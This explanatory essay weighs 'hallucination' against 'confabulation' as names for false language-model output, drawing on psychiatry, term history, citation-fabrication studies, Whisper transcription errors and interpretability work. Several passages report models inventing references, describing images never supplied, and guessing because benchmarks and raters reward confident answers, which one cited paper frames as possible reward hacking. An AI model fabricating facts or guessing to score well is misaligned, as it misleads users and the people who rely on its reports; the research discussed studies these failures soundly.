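# "Confabulation" or "hallucination": what to call false output from language models

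## The two words and the outputs they name

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Much of their output is accurate, but they sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Such false output is usually called "hallucination", a word from psychiatry. The main alternative is "confabulation", which comes from the study of memory disorders. The technology journalist Benj Edwards argued for "confabulation" in 2023, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since adopted it. People disagree about how much of the words' clinical meaning still applies when they describe language models.

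David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. According to a column in the NZ Herald (2023), the reply was "A Theory of Economic History" by Douglass North and Robert Thomas. The article does not exist, but the reply listed it as a 1969 publication in the *Journal of Economic History* with more than 30,000 citations and described it as a classic of its field.

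Almost every part of the reference is real, though. North was a Nobel laureate and a heavily cited economic historian who did write a book with Robert Thomas, and the journal exists. The title and year both come from a book by someone else, Hicks's *A Theory of Economic History* (Oxford University Press, 1969). A false output with invented specifics like these is a fabrication.

### How a model comes to write the reference

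Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained text generation with a network that knows only four letters, h, e, l and o, and trains on the single word "hello". Given the letter "h", the network assigns a score to each letter that might come next. Before training has done much, the scores might be 1.0 for h, 2.2 for e, −3.0 for l and 4.1 for o. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

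$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. With $T = 1$, the letter o gets a probability of about 84% and e about 13%. The correct letter is e, so the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the score for e and lower the others. It repeats this over the whole training text many times. To generate text, the program draws a letter at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again on the result. Lowering the temperature makes the draw more predictable by favoring the most likely letter, even when that letter is wrong. At $T = 0.5$, o would come up about 98% of the time.

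The model behind ChatGPT has a different internal design and works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, but it runs the same loop. Nobody has published the probabilities behind the answer Smerdon got, so the reconstruction below starts from his guess, reported in the NZ Herald column, about why this title and these authors came up.

1. The question goes in as a string of tokens. An answer that starts by restating it ("The most cited economics paper of all time is") has few natural continuations other than a title.
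2. Heavily cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, so "A Theory of Economic" is a probable opening. "History" is a likely next word.
3. The title is now part of the input. Authors usually follow titles, and after a title about economic history the name of a famous economic historian scores well. Once "Douglass North and" is on the page, his co-author Robert Thomas is a strong candidate.
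4. A journal comes next. The *Journal of Economic History* shares two words with the title and suits both authors. The year 1969 suits them too, and it may owe something to the Hicks book, though there is no way to tell from the output.
5. The question was about the *most cited* paper, so a very large number fits, and so does a remark about the paper's being a classic.

Each token is a reasonable continuation of the ones before it. The program never compares the growing sentence with a catalogue of publications, and in this basic form of generation it cannot withdraw the title if the authors don't match. It can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is the information training left in the weights, as opposed to text that a user or a search tool supplies in the prompt. The same process also produces correct references. If the training text repeats a title and its authors often enough,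 the most likely continuation is also the true one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that writing one token at a time is not itself the fault, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They asked three models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a thesis on boosting and online algorithms from 2002, DeepSeek gave one on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

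Their explanation starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore also be a good sorter, so where sorting is hard, generating must be at least as hard. For a base model, one that has only learned to imitate its training text, the result is

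$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated text that contains errors, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the rate of sorting mistakes, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that the training objective tends to keep small. The bound implies that a model will get some birthdays wrong even if its training text contains no mistakes. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it has not seen, so sorting is close to guesswork. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

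A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a poor model of language. Developers train base models further, often to reduce false output. Kalai and colleagues think fabrication survives this stage because most tests of model quality give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Under that scoring, a guess can only help. The account suits dissertation titles very well but Smerdon's question a little less well, because many documents presumably mention the most cited papers in economics, and rarity alone would not explain the miss.

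### How often models invent references

Walters and Wilder made the best-known early measurement, which *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fabricated references joined real authors to fictitious titles, as in Smerdon's case. Fabrication is more common on obscure topics. In a study by Linardon and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

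Other fabrications attach a nonexistent article to a real journal or a real catalogue number. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT supplied five medical references. It invented all five titles, and the identifiers it gave from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, led to unrelated papers. The same paper found that models still fabricate references when they can search the web. Authors and editors also miss such references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspect references in published biomedical papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

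Newer models produce false output less often in many settings, but not in all. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models on research mathematics, with no internet access for the models. The share of fake references rose from 10.2% to 20.1% in the DeepSeek pair and from 5.3% to 13.8% in the Kimi pair. It barely changed in one Qwen pair and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% in the other. The number of fake references per response rose in all four pairs because the newer models cited so much more.

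*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the dominant explanation for this persistence as a limit of capability, in which the model does not know the reference, cannot retrieve it, and produces the most plausible substitute. Two other explanations concern how developers train the models. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that training with search tools makes citation a habit that continues without the tools. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* emphasizes human and automated raters that reward answers that look well supported. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to anybody who does not check it, and checking takes a lot of work. Both explanations are still hypotheses, but they matter for the choice of word because a habit of citing and a gap in memory are different faults.

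### What the words mean in medicine

In clinical use, a hallucination is a percept that a waking person experiences without an appropriate stimulus from the outside world. This definition is Blom's, cited in *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), and computer scientists have also drawn on it. The word "waking" excludes dreams, and the lack of a stimulus separates hallucination from illusion, in which a person misreads something that is really there, such as a coat on a door. A hallucination is something perceived, such as a voice in an empty room, while a delusion is a false belief, such as a man's certainty that his neighbours are plotting against him. A person can have a delusion without hearing voices, and some people who hallucinate know that the voice or figure is not real.

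Confabulation is a memory disorder in which a person gives a false account, usually of his or her own past, without intending to deceive or realising that it is false. Neuropsychologists sometimes call this "honest lying". A patient who has been on a ward for weeks may describe yesterday's trip to the market in ordinary, coherent detail. Such accounts are seldom fantastic and often contain real memories from another time or place. Patients tend to remain confident in them despite contrary evidence.

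Confabulation is classically associated with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. It also occurs in Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, and after some brain injuries, particularly a burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, which supplies parts of the frontal lobes.

Clinicians distinguish two forms of confabulation. Provoked confabulation comes in reply to a question, for instance during a memory test, and is a common response to a faulty memory. Korsakoff patients are especially prone to it when asked about events in their own lives, or when the right answer would be "I don't know". Spontaneous confabulation occurs without prompting and is rarer. Some patients act on it, for example by trying to leave the hospital for a job that ended years ago.

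Researchers do not agree on what causes confabulation. Some attribute it to a fault in the search for a memory, others to a failure of the check that would normally reject a wrong one, and others to a failure to place events in time. Confabulation does not always occur with memory loss. In people with schizophrenia it does not seem to depend on a memory deficit, which is a problem for definitions of the word as the filling of a gap.

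### How the words reached computing

"Hallucination" entered computing as a term for something engineers wanted. In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published work on "hallucinating" faces, which meant turning a small, blurred image of a face into a sharp one. The blurred image does not hold enough information to recover the original, so the program adds detail it has learned from other faces. The resulting face is plausible but may not be quite the right one. A survey of text generation by Ji and colleagues credits Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term in computer vision, though Eric Mjolsness had used it in a doctoral thesis in 1986. The credit appears in a footnote, which a user copied into the OpenAI forum thread *Hallucination vs Confabulation*. The footnote adds that vision researchers make use of this kind of hallucination and do not try to avoid it. Later work on image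 captioning and object detection gave the word its negative sense, in which the system reports an object that is not in the picture.

Karpathy extended the word to language models in passing. He had trained a network on Wikipedia, and the imitation articles it generated included a link to a Yahoo page that did not exist. He wrote that the model "just hallucinated it". His tone was amused, and he was showing how much of Wikipedia's format the network had picked up. But the invented link closely resembles the invented paper in Smerdon's example.

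By the late 2010s, "hallucination" had become researchers' term for an error in machine translation, in which a neural system produced a fluent sentence unrelated to the one it was supposed to translate. Later work on automatic summaries used the word for any content inconsistent with the source document. Researchers separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add something the source does not support. A true statement in a summary could therefore count as a hallucination if the source did not contain it.

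When someone asks a chatbot for the most cited paper in economics, there is no source document for the answer to be faithful to, so it can only be checked against the facts. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the word spread to medicine, law and newspapers, generally in this broad sense, but the older senses remained in use. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases up to October 2023 and found 333 records that defined AI hallucination, with no consistent definition among them. Some definitions required irrelevance to the input, others factual error, and others nonsense.

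"Confabulation" also has a less familiar history in computing. Some neural networks store patterns and retrieve them from fragments. Given part of a pattern, the network settles into a stable state that reproduces the whole, but occasionally it settles into one that matches nothing it has learned. Researchers called such a state a confabulation, by analogy with a false memory, and the inventor Stephen Thaler built systems that generated these states on purpose and picked out the useful ones as new ideas. In 2005, Robert Hecht-Nielsen used the word for a theory of ordinary reasoning in which a network selects the concept that best fits the current context, so a confabulation in his sense could be correct.

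The current use of "confabulation" for chatbots comes more from its clinical meaning than from either of these. Some writers use the word in place of "hallucination", while others use it only for a narrower class of false output.

### What each word can imply

Someone who says that ChatGPT hallucinated or confabulated the North and Thomas paper may mean only that the paper does not exist. But a clinical word can carry clinical assumptions. The table lists six of them, each with the question it raises about a language model.

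| Possible claim | "Hallucination" in the clinic | "Confabulation" in the clinic | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something was perceived | Yes, by definition | No | Does a language model perceive anything that it could misperceive? |
| A memory is missing | No | Often, but not always | Do fabrications appear where the model lacks the information? |
| The speaker believes it | Often, though some people know better | Yes | Does a model hold anything to be true? |
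| No deceit is meant | Usually assumed | Yes, by definition | Could a model mean to deceive? |
| The speaker is ill | Often assumed | Usually | Does the comparison fit, and does it harm patients? |
| Nobody is to blame | Often assumed of the patient | Often assumed of the patient | Who is responsible for a false output? |

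## Whether a language model misperceives anything

The most common objection to "hallucination" is that the word means a false perception, and a model that only processes text does not perceive anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, gave the version that several later papers cite. They argue that using the word for a language model implies that the model perceives, which they take to mean that it becomes consciously aware of a sensory input. They see no evidence that any AI system has such awareness. A model without sensory experiences cannot mistake one for reality, so when it writes a false sentence, it is making something up, not "seeing" something that is absent.

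They recommend "confabulation" instead, and compare the two words in a short table:

| Word | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" | People commonly understand it; it captures the way a model creates something | It suggests sensory perception; it implies consciousness or subjective experience |
| "Confabulation" | It accurately describes output that depends on patterns and context; it does not imply consciousness | Fewer people understand it; it is less evocative |

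Tshilidzi Marwala repeated the objection in the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), writing that an AI system is not perceiving reality in the first place.

The objection combines a claim about input with a claim about experience, and one can be true without the other. A speed camera can misread a number plate, though nobody supposes that it is aware of the car. Whether a model receives input it could misread depends on the model, and many current ones accept pictures and sound. Adding a camera or a microphone does not settle whether a model is aware of anything.

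### Whether "confabulation" avoids the problem

The claim that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness is too strong. The word's clinical definition involves memory, intent and recognition, which clinicians normally attribute to a conscious patient. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes human confabulation as a breakdown of monitoring "within a conscious system". Even *Confabulation* (2024), which sets out the advantages of the word, calls both "confabulation" and "hallucination" anthropomorphising analogies.

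When applied to a language model, "confabulation" still keeps more of its clinical meaning than "hallucination" does. A hallucination is an experience, so not much is left of the meaning without one. A confabulation is an account that somebody gives, and a nurse can recognise one by comparing a patient's story with the ward records, without knowing what it is like to tell it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this distinction in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), where he describes confabulation as "primarily about doing, rather than experiencing". Someone who says that ChatGPT confabulated the North and Thomas paper has to drop the patient's memory from the clinical meaning, but can keep the false account.

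A model can produce false output without any element of chance. The half-trained "hello" network would have made an error even if it had always chosen the most likely letter, because that letter was wrong. Smith and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they say that the probabilistic way models produce text likely accounts for false output.

They also value "confabulation" for its analogy with the brain. Patients who confabulate are often unaware of their deficits, and such unawareness is common after strokes and injuries on the right side of the brain. They argue that the left hemisphere then dominates and works in a literal, simplistic and overly optimistic way. In their analogy, language models resemble a left hemisphere with nothing to restrain it, and a human who reviews the output takes the place of the missing right hemisphere.

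The anatomical evidence for the comparison is weak. Smith and colleagues base their description of the two hemispheres on a chapter of one book by Iain McGilchrist. They link confabulation to right-sided damage through unawareness of deficits, which they also report in dementia and schizophrenia. The classic causes of confabulation do not fit a right-sided pattern well either. Korsakoff's syndrome damages structures near the midline on both sides of the brain, and the aneurysms usually responsible affect the frontal lobes. De Boer and colleagues repeat the hemisphere idea, citing Smith and colleagues, but also describe an alternative in which the mind has a kind of editor. The editor checks a retrieved memory against other memories and the task at hand, and a confabulation is a response it failed to check. This account keeps the useful part of the comparison, a fluent source without a reliable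 check, and does not depend on the hemispheres.

*LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) had already made a related comparison with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres. These patients invent elaborate reasons for what the other half of the body is doing. Their cases are better evidence about hemispheres, but the patients are explaining their own actions, which is not much like making up a journal article.

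### Whether anyone takes the metaphor literally

A defender of "hallucination" can reply that the word has become a dead metaphor. Programmers talk about bugs without anyone thinking of insects, and perhaps engineers can say that a chatbot hallucinates without anyone picturing it seeing things. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) side with Smith and colleagues and would like to abandon the word, but they concede part of this reply. They describe "hallucination" as a metaphor for a feature of the output and say that the metaphor may mislead "if taken too literally".

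The metaphor does look dead among researchers. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The definitions in the review vary, but none of them refers to whether the model experiences anything. Kim and colleagues know the case for "confabulation" but still keep "hallucination" as their general term.

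Seth, however, worries about members of the public who are already inclined to think that chatbots are conscious, and he mentions Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had feelings. To someone like that, "hallucinate" may sound like a literal description. Marwala also believes that the word misleads the public. Both concerns are plausible, but neither writer offers evidence that the word changes what people believe about chatbots. And if people can get so used to "hallucination" that they stop noticing the metaphor, the same could happen with "confabulation", so this reply is mostly a reason not to worry about either word.

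### Misreading a supplied text

A text model has no eyes or ears, but it has an input. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas site, argues for "confabulation" partly because none of the errors result "from a misperception of the user's prompt". That is true in Smerdon's case, where ChatGPT addressed the question he had asked but gave a false answer.

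The argument that a language model misperceives nothing is less convincing when the prompt contains the facts. Berberette and colleagues give an invented example of a model translating a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumped over a creek. One faulty translation has a girl jumping over a river. The correct information was in the input, so the task required no memory of the boy. We would say that a human translator who wrote this had misread the sentence, not misremembered it, so "confabulation" is an awkward word for the error. Another faulty translation calls the creek "large", which adds a detail without contradicting the original, and "making things up" seems about right for that.

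Strictly, though, a misreading is an illusion, not a hallucination, because the stimulus exists. For example, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues borrow the term for a class of model errors. De Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of confabulation.

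The cause of an error is hard to tell from the output alone. Berberette and colleagues asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of $3x^2$, and it answered 12 instead of $12x$. They attributed this to the model misreading "two times" as an instruction to differentiate twice. But the second derivative is 6, so to get 12 the model would also have had to double it. It may instead have understood the question and dropped the $x$.

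### Pictures with something missing

Many chatbots now accept images. Typically, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the user's question to write a reply. Such a system can be wrong about what the picture shows.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested ten such models on 118 images of familiar objects from which they had removed an expected part. An aeroplane without engines would be an example. They asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible 93 to 98% of the time on the original images, but as not visible only 44 to 75% of the time on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, and most of its errors were "hard to see" answers. Qwen 3.5 Flash called the missing part clearly visible in just over half of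 the images.

Guo and colleagues then gave the models the result of a simulated object detector, which always failed to find the part. This helped most of the models, but the best score was still only 82%. Letting three of the models crop and enhance the images made little difference. The researchers picked and edited a small set of images to provoke this error, so the figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

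They also do not show that the models failed to register the gap. *NoLan* (2026) tested an older system, LLaVA-1.5, on questions such as whether an image contains an elephant. When the full system answered wrongly, its vision encoder could still predict with high accuracy whether the object was there. The error therefore seems to arise later, when the language model's bias toward what usually appears in pictures outweighs the information from the encoder. If the same is true of newer systems, "misperceives" is a questionable description even here, because the encoder's information was correct.

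The nearest match to the clinical definition is a description of a picture that does not exist. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models visual questions from 20 categories without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in model testing, most of them did so 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image they had not supplied, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its most frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack.

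Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a model's description of an image it was never given, and keep "hallucination" for invented details within a genuine task, such as a false citation in an essay. A psychiatrist might well swap the labels, since their "mirage" is an apparent percept with no stimulus. But these descriptions also least need a perceptual explanation. The researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test without the X-rays. On new questions from the test, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Since this model cannot take in images, a detailed visual description is poor evidence of visual processing.

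Oddly, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they let it assume that an image was present. They think that different mechanisms may be at work in the two conditions. Alternatively, the instruction to guess may simply make the model more cautious.

### Speech that nobody spoke

The case for "hallucination" is strongest in speech recognition. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) thought "confabulation" the better analogy for most false statements from text models, but found "hallucination" more suitable for systems that get an input signal wrong, including those for speech, vision and translation. They distinguished hallucinations from ordinary transcription errors, such as "this guy" for "the sky". De Boer and colleagues similarly call the errors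 of text models confabulations and consider speech-recognition errors closer to hallucinations, because these systems convert sound into text. They describe the analogy as "functional rather than experiential", meaning that the output resembles a false perception but the system does not hear anything.

Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, a transcription system from OpenAI. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for differences between the runs and checked these by hand. About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences. In one recording the speaker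 said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added text about a mixing bowl and softened butter. The method would miss invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

The researchers judged that 38% of the 312 transcriptions with invented text included explicit harms. Of the 312, 19% had violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% had made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% had false signs of authority, such as a video presenter's sign-off or a link to a website. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). People with aphasia pause more, and the researchers suspected that pauses led to invented text. Recordings with invented text did contain more time without speech, but only slightly more (29% of the recording against 26%).

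The effect of silence is easier to see in recordings without speech. Barański and colleagues gave a later version of Whisper 301,317 recordings of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, with random sampling switched off. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for about 35% of the invented transcripts, and the researchers attribute such phrases largely to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. When they cut or extended a recording, Whisper usually wrote something different, so the sound did not determine the words. These results fit the definition of a hallucination, because Whisper transcribed a voice when there was none, but they fit the idea of filling a gap with something familiar about equally well.

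Koenecke and colleagues considered the problem specific to OpenAI, because services from five other companies invented no text on 187 recordings where Whisper had. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored the other services. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech systems wrote text for a quarter or more of a set of noise-only files. Whisper had improved by December 2023, when it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings.

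As with pictures, the system seems to contain information that its output does not reflect. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that activity in the part of Whisper that processes audio differed measurably between recordings that led to invented text and those that did not. By adjusting that activity, they cut the rate of invented text on non-speech recordings from 87% to 27% for one large version of Whisper.

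De Boer and colleagues compare Whisper's violent passages with the abusive voices that many patients hear. This likeness may not mean much, since most of the invented passages in *Careless Whisper* contained no explicit harm and the most common invention in the larger test was "thank you". Their comparison of the conditions under which each occurs is more persuasive. Hearing loss makes auditory hallucinations more likely, raising the odds by about 2% per decibel, and Whisper is also more likely to invent words when the audio contains little speech.

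### Perception as controlled prediction

One explanation for this resemblance is that perception itself depends on prediction. According to predictive processing theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals that should be arriving from the senses and corrects itself when the actual signals differ. In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2019) therefore calls perception a controlled hallucination, and suggests that hallucination is a kind of uncontrolled perception. Seth describes human hallucinations in the same way.

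In a simple mathematical version, what a person perceives is a weighted average of an expectation $\mu$ and a sensory signal $x$:

$$\text{percept} = \frac{\pi_\mu\,\mu + \pi_x\,x}{\pi_\mu + \pi_x}$$

The weights $\pi$, called precisions, represent how reliable the brain takes each source to be. Let 1 stand for a voice and 0 for silence, and suppose somebody in a silent room expects to hear a voice. If the signal has nine times the weight of the expectation, the result is 0.1, and the person hears nothing. If the weights are reversed, the result is 0.9, and the person may hear a voice that is not there.

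De Boer and colleagues see the same pattern in Whisper. When the sound is faint or unclear, the regularities Whisper learned in training dominate, and it writes something people often say. They add that Whisper does not carry out this kind of inference and shares only the general logic of prediction under uncertainty.

Text models also predict, but their predictions are compared with real text only during training. When a trained model writes an answer from memory, no outside signal corrects an output such as "A Theory of Economic History".

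If the theory is right, the contrast between perceiving and making things up is less sharp than Smith and colleagues suggest, because people make up much of what they perceive and then check it. But this does not favour "hallucination" over "confabulation", because de Boer and colleagues use the same framework to explain both conditions as predictions that were not corrected.

It also does not follow that a model has experiences. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* points out that some of the brain's predictive mechanisms, such as mismatch negativity (an automatic response to an unexpected sound), do not seem to involve consciousness. Prediction alone is therefore not enough for consciousness, and the theory has to explain what makes some predictions conscious. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, agrees that this is unclear but thinks the way a system models itself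 could explain it.

Seth doubts that the kind of computation digital computers perform is enough for consciousness. The same software can run on different hardware, but he argues that what a brain does cannot be separated from what it is in this way. So although he regards human perception and hallucination as closely related, he prefers to say that chatbots confabulate rather than hallucinate.

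## Whether fabrication fills a gap in what the model knows

The best-known argument for "confabulation" is about memory. Benj Edwards made it in April 2023 in a long *Ars Technica* article on why ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat make things up. Willison (2023) recommended the article in *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up*. Edwards considered "confabulation" the better metaphor because a person who confabulates fills a gap in memory convincingly, without meaning to deceive anyone. ChatGPT does not work like a brain, but Edwards thought it also fills gaps creatively.

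The comparison holds only if models fabricate where they lack information and patients confabulate where they lack memories. De Boer and colleagues accept both claims but point out that the gaps differ. A patient cannot recall something that happened to him, whereas a language model has no past of its own to recall, and its gaps come from limits in the training text or in what the weights retain of it. The likeness is therefore in their behaviour, since both give a coherent answer where "I don't know" would be correct.

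### Missing facts and poor methods

Many fabrications do occur where the information is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. Few documents are likely to mention the date. (Some researchers treat this kind of variation between attempts as the mark of a confabulation.)

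Other false outputs have nothing to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, and the word is in the question. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. The task is difficult because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word one letter at a time and gets 1. The researchers therefore attribute the error to a poor model, meaning one without a good way of doing the task, rather than to a missing fact.

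A person who miscounts the letters in a word has not confabulated, and it would be odd to say that DeepSeek-V3 has when it makes the same mistake. Edwards's argument fits invented references and birthdays better than it fits false output in general.

### How a model registers a familiar name

A model that lacks a fact does not have to invent one. Chatbots often decline to answer questions about people they have no information on, so something in the model must differ between names it has information about and names it does not. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied what they call "knowledge awareness" and its relation to false output.

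In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanisms behind the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic. They searched the network for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. A review of the paper summarises what they found about names.

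1. A circuit that leads to a refusal is active by default, as if every name were unfamiliar.
2. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features. These suppress the refusal, and Claude answers.
3. An unfamiliar name does not activate them, so the refusal stands and Claude replies that it does not know.
4. A name such as Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if Claude lacks the particular fact. It then produces a plausible answer, which may be false.

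The Karpathy in the last step is the same researcher who wrote in 2015 that his network had "hallucinated" a link.

If ChatGPT has a similar mechanism, it would help to explain the answer Smerdon got. Famous economics papers are a familiar subject, so the model would not have refused, even though it could not produce the right title. The mechanism would also explain why fabricated answers so often concern real people. The model should be less likely to fabricate answers about completely obscure names, and most likely to do so about names that appear in its training data often enough for it to recognize them but too rarely for it to have learned much about them.

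On this account, a model fabricates when it lacks a fact and a signal of familiarity also comes on when it should not. That mistaken signal is closer to the clinical idea of a failed check than to a gap in memory.

However, the finding concerns one small model, and "known entity" is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern of activity. A base model only imitates its training text, in which people seldom answer a question by saying they have no information, so the tendency to decline presumably comes from later training. The circuit shows how Claude arrives at an answer or a refusal, but not why training leaves the balance between them where it is.

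### Why a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues explain that balance by the way people grade models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,k$$

Most tests deduct no points for a wrong answer, so $k = 0$. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, compared with 0 for declining to answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores about 0.003 points on average.

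With a penalty of 3 the same 10% guess earns $0.1 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.6$. Guessing now pays only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k} = \frac{3}{4}$$

so a model should answer when it is more than 75% confident and decline otherwise.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each knows enough to answer the same 60 questions correctly. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses at them and gets four right, for a total of 64.

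| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

If false statements carry no penalty, the model that made 36 of them scores higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions to graders suggest that admitting ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication. In several of the tests, another language model does the grading and may occasionally mark a fabricated answer as correct.

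They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. They want the rule added to the main tests that developers already compete on, because one more specialised test of false output would have little effect alongside dozens that reward guessing.

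A leaderboard, however, affects a model only if developers choose their training methods with the scores in mind, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. The raters who may encourage fake citations affect training more directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, and a second program, the reward model, learns this preference from their ratings and rewards the language model accordingly.

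Some evidence suggests that later training can make a model's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI that compares GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses such rewards. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. Answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse. Choosing between four letters is very different from inventing a reference, but the comparison suggests that a model can lose some of its ability to express doubt while its knowledge stays much the same.

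Pressure to answer affects people too. When an interviewer makes children answer questions about things that never happened, the children may later mistake their invented answers for memories. But children who know that the interviewer is testing their accuracy say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions about as often as adults do.

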